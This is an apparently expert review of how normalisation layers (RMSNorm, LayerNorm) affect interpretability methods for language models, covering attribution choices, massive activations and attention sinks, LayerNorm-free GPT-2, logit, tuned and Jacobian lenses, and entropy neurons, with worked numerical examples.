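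*S2D* (2026) collects evidence that these outliers are by-products of training. It cites work in which Adam-trained models developed an excess kurtosis above 100, compared with 0 for a normal distribution, and in which rotating the basis removed the outliers without reducing performance. The evidence for Adam's role is fairly strong, but Adam may not fully explain the outliers. *Content based privilege transformer residual streams*, a forum post, notes that the 2023 paper did not claim a full explanation, and asks whether models also favour directions that depend on the content of the text.

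This is consistent with the symmetry result, which concerns the set of models that compute the same function. Training produces one member of that set, and training with Adam tends to produce one with outliers along the coordinate axes. An analyst can remove these outliers by rotating the basis without changing the logits, but rotation preserves vector lengths, so any effect of a very long vector on RMSNorm's divisor remains.

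Sweeney also observes that Adam's running estimates do survive signed permutations, since squaring a gradient removes its sign and reordering the coordinates only reorders the estimates. Adam can therefore favour the axes as a group, but not coordinate 217 over coordinate 218, or positive values over negative ones. The random starting weights and the order of the training data determine which coordinate becomes an outlier. If coordinate 217 is an outlier in a base model, it will probably be one in that model's fine-tuned versions too, but a new pretraining run could produce the outlier at any coordinate.

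## Dividing by the vector's length and the limits of additive attribution

After folding, a normalisation layer only divides the stream vector by a number that depends on the whole vector. Each head's output therefore rescales everything else in the stream before it reaches later matrices. An analyst splitting a later matrix's output into contributions has to decide how to count this rescaling, and the choice can change the sign of a contribution.

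### The derivative of the division

Leave out $\epsilon$ and the gain, and write $r = \|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ for the root mean square of $x$, so that RMSNorm outputs $n(x) = x/r$. The derivative of $r$ with respect to coordinate $x_j$ is $x_j/(dr)$. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial n_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{r}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{x_i x_j}{d\,r^2}\right), \qquad \text{or} \qquad J(x) = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

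where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives. The bracket removes the component of any small change that lies along $x$ itself, because stretching $x$ enlarges numerator and divisor by the same factor. Hence $J(x)\,x = 0$. LayerNorm's Jacobian has the same form with the centred vector in place of $x$, and it also removes the uniform direction.

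This has an awkward consequence for gradient-times-input, a common attribution method that multiplies each part of an input by the derivative of the output with respect to that part. Suppose a later quantity $f$ depends on $x$ only through $n(x)$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to $n(x)$. The contributions of all the coordinates of $x$ add up to

$$x^\top J^\top g = (Jx)^\top g = 0$$

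The total is zero for any $f$, however large $f$ is. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm with $\epsilon$ included in *XAI for Transformers*: the total before the norm equals the total after it times $1 - \text{Var}/(\text{Var}+\epsilon)$. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 remains. They call this "relevance collapse".

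The zero sum applies fully to the last stream vector because it reaches the unembedding only through the final norm. Earlier stream vectors also bypass each norm along the residual path, so their totals need not be zero.

### Three numbers for one contribution

Take two components, $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$, which add up to the stream vector $x = (3, 4)$. Its root mean square is $5/\sqrt{2} \approx 3.54$, so RMSNorm without a gain returns (0.85, 1.13). Suppose a later layer reads the first coordinate, 0.85. Component $b$ is zero there, and its contribution depends on the method:

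| Method | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Deletion | 0.85 | −0.57 | 0.28 |

An analyst who freezes the scale divides each component by 3.54, the divisor the model used. Deleting $b$ and recomputing the divisor lowers it to 2.12, which raises the reading from 0.85 to 1.41.

For a component $c$ and a reading direction $u$, the three methods compute

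$$\text{frozen} = \frac{u \cdot c}{r}, \qquad \text{gradient} = \frac{u \cdot c}{r} - \frac{x \cdot c}{\|x\|^2}\; u \cdot n(x), \qquad \text{deletion} = \frac{u \cdot c}{r} + u \cdot (x - c)\left(\frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{r'}\right)$$

where $r'$ is the root mean square of $x - c$. The gradient method charges each component with a part of the total reading, in proportion to its share of the squared length. These shares sum to 1, so the charges use up the whole reading.

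Each number is correct for a different question. The frozen figure of 0 is what $b$ contributed in the direction of the reading, at the scale the model actually used. The gradient figure measures how the reading responds to a slight change in the size of $b$; 1% more of $b$ lowers the reading by about 0.0054. The deletion figure measures the effect of removing $b$ while leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. Only the frozen contributions add up to the reading, which is why they suit direct logit attribution.

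The gradient also predicts the effects of larger changes poorly. Doubling $b$ lowers the reading by 0.35, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.54. Replacing $b$ with $(0, -4)$ leaves the length of $x$ at 5 and the reading at 0.85, but the gradient predicts a rise of 1.09. Freezing the divisor correctly predicts no change. Freezing can therefore be more accurate than differentiating when an experimenter swaps a component for one of similar length, as often happens between two closely matched prompts.

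A component's frozen contribution, calculated with the RMSNorm divisor held fixed, can be misleading even when the component is small. Suppose a head supplies 1% of the residual stream's squared length, at right angles to everything else, and contributes 0.1 of a reading of 20. Deleting the head removes that 0.1 but also shrinks the divisor, which raises the remaining 19.9 by about 0.5%, or 0.1. The reading therefore barely changes, even though the head's frozen contribution is 0.1.

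In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement in GPT-2 small. They computed each attention head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, once with the frozen scale and once by deleting the head's output at the final norm. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the deletion effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The comparison used single logits, so part of the difference may be a shift common to all tokens, which the softmax cancels. Even so, the difference is large enough that a ranking of heads by frozen contributions needs to be checked by deletion.

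### Frozen denominators in current methods

Ali and colleagues worked with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass a model's output value backwards, layer by layer, while keeping the total the same. They address the collapse by treating LayerNorm's divisor as a constant during the backward pass, which takes one call in code to stop gradients from flowing through it. This leaves the model's output unchanged, and ordinary gradient-times-input on the modified model then gives the corrected result. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that a similar rule works for RMSNorm.

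AttnLRP, a 2024 extension of LRP by Achtibat and colleagues, uses an identity rule for normalisation layers, which passes each coordinate's relevance through unchanged. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the same mapping to LayerNorm and RMSNorm and describes it as an approximation. For RMSNorm, the identity rule and the constant divisor are the same thing. If $y_i = x_i/r$ with $r$ held fixed, then

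$$x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{r}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i} = y_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

A gain doesn't change this, because it multiplies each coordinate separately. For LayerNorm, the two rules agree on the total but not on single coordinates, because subtracting the mean mixes the coordinates. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image models, lists the two as one rule, although they match exactly only without mean subtraction. Its program usefully stops if any normalisation layer that computes statistics from its input is still running without the modification, since one missed layer would be enough to bring back the collapse.

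Researchers have extended the rule from explaining predictions to finding circuits. In activation patching, an experimenter replaces an internal activation with the corresponding one from another prompt and measures the change in output, which takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference in each activation between the two prompts by a gradient. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces that gradient with LRP coefficients, which are computed with the divisor in LayerNorm and RMSNorm held constant.

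Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to", where the model should name A. The second sentence in each pair swapped the two names. On all eight models, including the RMSNorm models Qwen2 and Gemma 2, the new estimates correlated more strongly with activation patching results than the old ones did. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. But Jafari and colleagues also changed the rules for attention weights, activation functions and gated MLPs, so we can't tell from this result how much the constant divisor helped. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same rules, with gradients blocked through the RMSNorm divisor, to study whether the circuits these methods find are consistent.

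Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, freeze divisors to build attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Their method has four main steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparsely active features that stands in for the model's MLPs.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators.
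3. Hold both at their recorded values, and add the transcoder's remaining errors back as constants.
4. Compute the linear effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the logits.

Each feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so the graph is additive by construction. The resulting model matches the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt, but this match does not show how the model would respond to a change.

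Ameisen and colleagues tested that separately by applying the same perturbations to both versions of an 18-layer model, with attention patterns frozen in both. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over later layers and affected the size of the changes far more than their direction. They suspect that the missing denominators are the reason, but they did not isolate this cause, and the transcoder's own errors could also be responsible.

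The two-component example shows why a frozen divisor would distort the size of an effect. Multiplying $a$ by ten gives a reading of 8.49 with the frozen divisor. The real norm gives 1.40 because its divisor grows too, and no coordinate of a two-dimensional normalised vector can exceed $\sqrt{2}$. Attribution graphs are a better guide to the relative size of effects than to their absolute size. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

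### Massive activations and attention sinks

The divisor matters most where a few coordinates are far larger than the others. Mingjie Sun and colleagues described these massive activations in 2024 and found them almost only at the first token of a text and at delimiters such as full stops and newlines. The same tokens are often attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention from many heads whatever the token means.

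Suppose two coordinates of a 4,096-wide vector equal 1,000 and the other 4,094 are each 1 or −1. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which is 22.1 here and would be 1 without the outliers. After normalisation the two outliers are about 45 and the rest about 0.045 in magnitude, so later layers receive the other coordinates shrunk by a factor of about 22. Two such vectors with unrelated signs in the other coordinates are nearly the same after normalisation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998.

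In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced this process through Llama and Qwen models, all of which use RMSNorm. The MLPs in one or two early layers write the extreme values into the stream. The values persist because later layers add only small amounts to those coordinates, typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel them by writing values of opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP of the seventh layer creates the outliers, and the MLPs of the last two layers, the 35th and 36th, remove them.

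The gated MLP produces the jump by multiplication. For the affected tokens, SiLU barely changes its input, so each output coordinate is close to a quadratic function of the normalised stream vector. In a few output coordinates, this function has a very large coefficient along one direction, which is almost the same for all of them. A token whose vector points in that direction produces all the outliers together, in nearly fixed proportions.

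The first token reaches that direction because it can attend only to itself, so its attention output is the same linear function of its own normalised vector in every prompt. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary entry at the first position and found that 127,956 of Llama 3 8B's 128,256 tokens produced massive activations there. Delimiters reach the direction in a similar way. Their embeddings line up with the RMSNorm gain in early layers, which makes their normalised vectors unusually long, so several heads at those positions attend mostly to the delimiter itself.

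*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) gives a consistent account of the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the first token also diverges from the others at a single layer. The difference first appears in the output of that layer's RMSNorm, and the MLP then amplifies it. Dividing by the root mean square gives every token's vector the same length, so the difference in size at the norm's output must come from the learned gain. If an analyst folds the gain into the MLP's input weights, the effect will appear in those weights.

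Normalisation also links massive activations to attention sinks. A sink token's normalised vector is almost the same in every prompt, so its key is nearly constant too. Sun and colleagues found that a sink token's keys for one head usually span only one or two dimensions. If the head's typical queries lie closer to those keys than to other tokens' keys, the head attends to the sink by default. Because the normalised vector barely changes, this attention moves little information about the token itself, even when the attention weight is close to 1.

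Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks need massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch with different normalisation, each on 100 billion tokens. One variant added a second RMSNorm to the output of each block. Another replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately without computing the vector's length.

| Normalisation | Perplexity (lower is better) | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
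|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| RMSNorm before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Both changes greatly shrank the outliers without hurting perplexity, and the sinks remained. So a model can form sinks without relying on massive activations, which are a by-product of one particular design. Once the outliers dominate the vector, increasing their size also matters less. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%.

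*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that training produces the massive outlier activations because they limit the gradient that attention sinks concentrate at a few tokens. By the Jacobian above, a norm can multiply a gradient by at most its largest gain divided by the root mean square of its input, so very little gradient passes back through the norm at a token with a huge stream vector. This bound is proven and makes the explanation plausible, but the explanation is still a hypothesis.

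The first token needs separate treatment. In the numerical example, a component outside the two outlier coordinates has a frozen contribution 22 times smaller than it would have without the outliers, and gradients along its direction shrink by the same factor. Deleting the MLP that wrote the outliers makes every other component 22 times larger in the next layer's input. A large deletion effect at this position may therefore come from the change in the divisor rather than from later layers using the MLP's output.

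### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Fine-tuning GPT-2 to remove LayerNorm makes the divisor constant, which avoids the choice between frozen scale and deletion. Stefan Heimersheim introduced this method for GPT-2 small in a 2024 workshop paper, and Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended it to the larger models. They replaced LayerNorm's standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over the tokens in recent batches, which leaves a linear map that can be folded into the next weights.

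Removing every norm at once breaks the model beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues therefore removed them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, and let the loss settle after each removal. They started with the norms before the MLPs, layer by layer, then removed those before attention, and ended with the final norm. In the attention step, they handled the input to queries and keys separately from the input to values.

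Large differences in stream length between tokens can destabilise training when there is no norm to even them out. An extra loss term therefore penalised variation in the standard deviation across positions at the final norm. The target value excluded the first token and end-of-text tokens, whose vectors are much longer than the rest. An earlier version without this term had worked for GPT-2 small but failed on larger models.

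The comparison below includes a control model that received the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. Losses are average cross-entropy on held-out OpenWebText. The last column gives the extra loss relative to the original model on a filtered version of the Pile, a mixed text collection.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Cost against control | Cost on filtered Pile |
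|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| XL | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The models without LayerNorm beat the originals on OpenWebText, but only because of the fine-tuning, so the fair comparison is with the fine-tuned control. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gap to that control. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model's average loss was 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). A very small number of sequences caused almost all of the difference in average loss. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident, partly because certain neurons affect the output's confidence through the final norm.

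Baroni and colleagues then repeated two standard analyses. One was direct logit attribution, which became exact. The difference between a head's contribution, computed with the divisor frozen, and the effect of deleting the head fell from 49% to 0%, as it must when the divisor is a constant. The difference was 58% in the control model, so fine-tuning alone did not reduce it.

Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, although Neel Nanda, who introduced the method, had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for it. Baroni and colleagues compared the method's estimates with activation patching on 480 prompts of the same two-name kind, at the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small. The average change in error after the removal was indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the model, such as the softmax or the MLPs, cause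 most of the error.

If a constant divisor does little by itself, the large gains that Jafari and colleagues reported probably come mainly from the rules for attention and activation functions. The two experiments do not settle this, because Baroni and colleagues changed the model and retrained it, while Jafari and colleagues changed only the backward pass. Switching on one rule at a time in the same model would test this directly.

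In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm also eliminated a jump in the length of the first token's residual stream vector. With LayerNorm, the length rises from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without it, the length stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout, similar to other tokens, even in runs without the extra loss term. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that attention sinks can remain after massive activations are gone.

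The preprint concludes that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, makes the weaker claim that these particular models can perform comparably without it. That claim fits the evidence better, given the remaining performance gap and the failures on the unfiltered Pile.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable removal of RMSNorm from a trained model. Baroni and colleagues list more recent models as future work. A Llama-style network can reach a similar perplexity with DynamicTanh, which doesn't divide by the vector's length, but its developers trained it that way from the start, and the squashing function is itself nonlinear. Analysts of existing Llama or Qwen models still have to choose between freezing the scale and recomputing it.

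## Reading the unembedding through a final RMSNorm

The last normalisation layer feeds only the unembedding, so its divisor scales every logit at once. Let $u_v$ be the unembedding row for token $v$, $g$ the final gain, $x$ the stream after the last block and $r$ its root mean square. A Llama-style model computes

$$\ell_v = \frac{(u_v \odot g)\cdot x}{r} = \frac{1}{r}\Big[(u_v \odot g)\cdot e + \sum_{l,h} (u_v \odot g)\cdot a_{l,h} + \sum_l (u_v \odot g)\cdot m_l\Big]$$

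where $e$ is the token embedding, $a_{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of that layer's MLP. For Llama 3 8B the bracket has 1,057 terms: one embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs. With a frozen scale they add up exactly to the logit, and direct logit attribution is the list of these terms.

For GPT-2, with $\mu$ the mean of the stream's coordinates, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $b$ the final bias, the logit is

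$$\ell_v = \frac{(u_v \odot g)\cdot (x - \mu\mathbf{1})}{\sigma} + u_v \cdot b$$

| Part of the logit | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1 term | 1 term |
| Position vector | 1 term | none |
| Attention heads | 144 terms | 1,024 terms |
| Attention biases | 12 terms | none |
| MLPs | 12 terms | 32 terms |
| Constant from the final norm | $u_v \cdot b$ | none |
| Uniform component of each term | removed | counted |
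| Divisor | standard deviation | root mean square |

The constant $u_v \cdot b$ depends only on the weights, so it adds the same amount to token $v$'s logit at every position of every text. It acts as a default preference among tokens, and the divisor doesn't scale it. An RMSNorm model has no such term, so any preference for "the" over "thermocline" has to come from the residual stream.

Llama-style layers have no biases either, so no layer can directly add a fixed vector to the residual stream. A nearly fixed vector could come from the part that all token embeddings share, from MLP neurons that are active on almost every token, or from heads that attend to the first token, whose normalised vector barely changes between prompts. Whatever its source, the final RMSNorm divides this vector along with the rest of the stream, so its effect on the logits shrinks when other components lengthen the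 stream, whereas GPT-2's constant stays the same.

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, folded the final gain into the unembedding of the 7B, 13B and 70B LLaMA 2 models and computed its singular value decomposition, which ranks perpendicular directions in the residual stream by how much the matrix amplifies them. One direction was amplified far more than the rest, and the tokens' projections onto it correlated closely with their frequency. A component that writes along this direction therefore raises or lowers the logits of common tokens as a group.

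Models with a final bias also adjust their default output through the residual stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M that shift each token's logit roughly in proportion to the log of its frequency, and similar neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B. One of the Pythia 410M neurons suppresses common tokens, which the model otherwise overpredicts, and so brings the output closer to the actual token frequencies.

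### Centring over the vocabulary

A component can raise a token's logit and still make that token less likely, if it raises the others more. Take the stream vector (3, 1, 1, −1) and the gains (0.5, 1, 2, 1) from the folding example. Suppose the vector is the sum of an embedding (1, 1, 0, 0), a head output (2, −1, 0, 1) and an MLP output (0, 1, 1, −2), and that the vocabulary has two tokens, A with unembedding row (1, 1, 0, 2) and B with row (1, 0, 0.5, 0). The frozen contributions, rounded separately, are:

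| Component | To A | To B | To A, centred | To B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Head | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| MLP | −1.73 | 0.58 | −1.15 | 1.15 |
| Logit | 0.29 | 1.44 | −0.58 | 0.58 |

The head adds 0.58 to B's logit, so it appears to support B in the raw list. But it adds twice as much to A's logit, and its contribution to B is negative in the centred columns.

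Centring the unembedding means subtracting the average row, taken over the whole vocabulary, from every row. This shifts all logits at a position by the same amount, which the softmax ignores, so B has a probability of 76% either way. The shift is uniform whichever normalisation layer comes before the unembedding, so centring the unembedding is exact under both LayerNorm and RMSNorm. An analyst who only compares two tokens can skip it, since the difference between their logits doesn't change.

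Centring over the vocabulary is easy to confuse with centring the stream, because both operations can act on the same matrix. If the matrix has one row per token, centring over the vocabulary subtracts the mean of each column. Centring the stream subtracts the mean of each row, which removes the row's component along the uniform direction and is wrong for an RMSNorm model. In the example, this mistake would double the gap between the two logits to 2.31 and raise B's probability to 91%. Some libraries store the unembedding transposed, which swaps the two axes, so an analyst should check that centring leaves the probabilities unchanged.

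Google's Gemma 2 breaks the rule for another reason. It passes its logits through a soft cap before the softmax:

$$\ell'_v = 30 \tanh(\ell_v / 30)$$

The cap keeps every logit between −30 and 30, and its effect depends on their absolute level. Logits of 30 and 25 become 22.8 and 20.5, which makes the first token about 11 times as likely as the second. Subtracting 20 from both before the cap gives 9.6 and 5.0 instead, which makes the first token about 109 times as likely. TransformerLens therefore turns off centring of the unembedding for models with capped logits and logs a warning.

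Direct logit attribution still works on the logits before the cap, and the cap never changes their order because $\tanh$ is always increasing. But a component that raises all of Gemma 2's logits equally can lower the model's confidence. Without the cap, the same component would not change the output probabilities, so centring the attribution would correctly remove its contribution.

### Tied and scaled embeddings

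In a model with tied embeddings, the same vector $e_v$ represents token $v$ at the input and at the output. The current token $t$ then contributes

$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_k g_k\, e_{t,k}\, e_{v,k}$$

to the logit of $v$ through its embedding alone. Apart from the divisor, this is symmetric in the two tokens. If the embedding of "Barack" favours "Obama" as the next token, the embedding of "Obama" favours "Barack" just as much, and other components have to supply the difference. With positive gains, each token's embedding also adds to that token's own logit, so a reading taken before the first block tends to return the input token.

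Folding the final gain leaves these numbers unchanged but hides the symmetry. The unembedding row becomes $g \odot e_v$ while the embedding remains $e_v$, and the two usually point in different directions. An analyst who compares embedding and unembedding vectors after folding could mistake the gain for something the model learned separately about inputs and outputs. This affects Llama 3.2 1B and 3B but not Llama 3 8B.

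Gemma models also multiply each token embedding by $\sqrt{d}$ before the first block, which is 48 in the 2B version of Gemma 2. A reading of the stream at layer 0 is almost the same with or without this factor, because RMSNorm divides it out. The factor matters for attribution at the end of the network, where the embedding is one term among many. If an analyst takes the embedding from the raw weight matrix, its contribution comes out 48 times too small, and the terms no longer add up to the logit.

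### The logit lens on an RMSNorm model

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 as a way to see what a model would predict if it stopped early. On an RMSNorm model it takes three steps:

1. Take the stream vector after some layer and divide it by its own root mean square.
2. Multiply each coordinate by the gain of the final norm.
3. Multiply by the unembedding, apply the soft cap if the model has one, and take the softmax.

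The gain in the second step must come from the final norm, because the unembedding was trained on coordinates scaled by that gain. The gain of the next block's input norm suits that block's matrices instead. An analyst who has already folded the final gain into the unembedding skips the second step.

Skipping the final RMSNorm's gains can change which token has the highest logit. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 2), the gains are 0.5 and 2, and the unembedding uses the first coordinate as the first token's logit and the second coordinate as the second token's. The root mean square is 2.55, so the logits are 0.59 and 1.57, and the second token leads. Without the gains they are 1.18 and 0.78, and the first token leads. A script applies the gains twice if it runs the original norm on a model whose gains are already folded into the unembedding, which gives logits of 0.29 and 3.14. The second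 token still leads in this example, but its probability rises from 73% to 94%.

An error in the divisor does less harm. It multiplies all logits by the same positive number, which keeps their order but changes how sharply the softmax separates them. In the example, leaving out the division raises the second token's probability to 92%. Using a divisor ten times too large, perhaps one saved from a much later layer, lowers it to 52%. A logit lens with the wrong scale therefore still gives usable rankings, but not usable probabilities, entropies or comparisons of confidence between layers.

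For GPT-2, the divisor can even change the ranking of tokens, because the constant $u_v \cdot b$ is not divided. For example, if two tokens get 2 and 0 from the stream before the division, and 0 and 1 from the constant, their logits are 2 and 1 when the divisor is 1. When the divisor is 4, the logits are 0.5 and 1, so the second token leads.

### Tuned and Jacobian lenses

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent tokens in the same directions as the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as "often brittle". In GPT-Neo, it returns implausible tokens until close to the output. GPT-Neo uses LayerNorm and learned position vectors, so RMSNorm and rotary embeddings can't be the cause of this failure.

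The tuned lens replaces the stream vector $h$ at each layer $l$ with $A_l h + c_l$ before the final norm. The matrix $A_l$ and the vector $c_l$ are trained so that the reading matches the model's actual output. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and reliable than the logit lens.

Matching the output can hide intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran the tuned lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it often showed the final answer from early layers on. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the vector $c_l$. Because $c_l$ is the same for every input, the tuned lens had mostly learned a default prediction there.

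They proposed the Jacobian lens instead, which measures how a small change at layer $l$ affects the end of the stream:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_l h)\big)$$

The average covers 1,000 text samples, all positions $t$ and all positions $t' \ge t$, so the lens also picks up words that the model may produce later. The formula uses the model's final norm, so everything above about its gain and divisor also applies.

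Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, such as Mars in a question whose answer is "red". The Jacobian lens ranked the concept higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets of prompts. Its margin over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the factual multi-step questions, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last. On the multi-step questions, removing a concept's Jacobian lens direction from the stream changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit lens or tuned lens direction.

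Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet 4.5's architecture, so results on open-weight models matter here. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026) reports that Nanda and two students reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an RMSNorm model, with only 25 text samples. They left out the first four tokens of each sample because those tokens' residual stream vectors had unusually large norms. Nanda also points out that versions of the lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly in Anthropic's tests, so most of the gain comes from including later tokens. The public upload *jspace-lenses* provides fitted matrices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

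A self-described beginner's replication on GPT-2 got the opposite result. On 60 held-out prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own top prediction lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 text samples instead of 30 made no difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sample improved its typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, but the logit lens still did better.

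Gurnee and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but their paper already covers part of this result. They report that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens in most of the network, and they don't regard this as a defect. The replication didn't test for unstated concepts, but it did test prediction of the next few tokens, where the Jacobian lens should have had an advantage, and the lens did worse there too. The GPT-2 result is therefore hard to dismiss, although it comes from one person's code on two small models.

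In the same experiment, GPT-2's constant logit had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting it worsened the correct token's typical rank under the logit lens at layer 0 from 43 to 910. Much of the lens's apparent success in GPT-2's first layers therefore comes from a preference for common tokens that doesn't depend on the residual stream. An RMSNorm model has no such constant, so comparing early-layer ranks between GPT-2 and a Llama-style model requires subtracting GPT-2's constant first.

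### Directions the unembedding ignores

A component can also change the output without pushing any token up or down. Suppose a component $c$ is at right angles to the rest of the stream $x$, and the unembedding doesn't respond to it. Its frozen contribution to every logit is zero, but it still lengthens the stream, and the logits become

$$\ell_v(x + c) = \frac{\ell_v(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \|c\|^2/\|x\|^2}}$$

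With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the first token has a probability of 87%. If $c$ is as long as $x$, all logits shrink by a factor of 1.41 and that probability falls to 77%. If $c$ is 1.73 times as long as $x$, the logits halve and the probability falls to 67%. $c$ changes only the model's confidence, not the order of the tokens.

To find such directions, an analyst first has to fold the gain into the unembedding, because the gain scales each coordinate before the unembedding reads it. Centring the unembedding over the vocabulary also matters, because the softmax is unaffected by a direction that moves all logits equally. The uniform direction can be one of these directions in an RMSNorm model if the unembedding responds weakly to it, but not in GPT-2.

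Trained models use this route. Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer that had large output weights but barely affected the logits. This was puzzling because training with weight decay penalises large weights. Researchers called them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output distribution, which is high when a model is unsure. Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding of GPT-2 small hardly responds to about a dozen of 768 directions, and that the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these.

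They tested the explanation by setting each neuron's activation to its average value and measuring the change in the model's loss, once normally and once with the final norm's divisor held fixed. The part of the effect that disappears with a fixed divisor must have passed through it. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two measurements hardly differed. For six entropy neurons they differed a lot, and the same pattern appeared in other models:

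| Model | Normalisation | Share of the effect that passes through the final divisor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LayerNorm | about 80% |
| Phi-2 | LayerNorm | about 80% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | RMSNorm | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | RMSNorm | 30–40% |

Models with either type of norm appear at both levels, so the type of norm doesn't explain the difference. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. In a version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout, the unembedding responded more weakly to the ten or so directions it reads least than in an otherwise identical version trained without it. This is one comparison on a small model, and it concerns the unembedding, not the neurons.

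The paper's appendix lists centring the writing weights as a standard step, with no exception for LLaMA 2 or Gemma. The comparison with a fixed divisor doesn't depend on centring, so anyone reimplementing the analysis on an RMSNorm model should leave it out.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, number 2,378 in the last layer, slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row, so that induction heads could predict the second copy with high confidence. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-copy average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Making one induction head attend only to the first token cut the neuron's average activation on the second copy from about 9 to about 4, so the neuron responds, at least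 indirectly, to the head's activity. In LLaMA 2 7B, limiting the strongest entropy neuron in the same way also made the model more confident, which lowered the loss on correct predictions and raised it on wrong ones.

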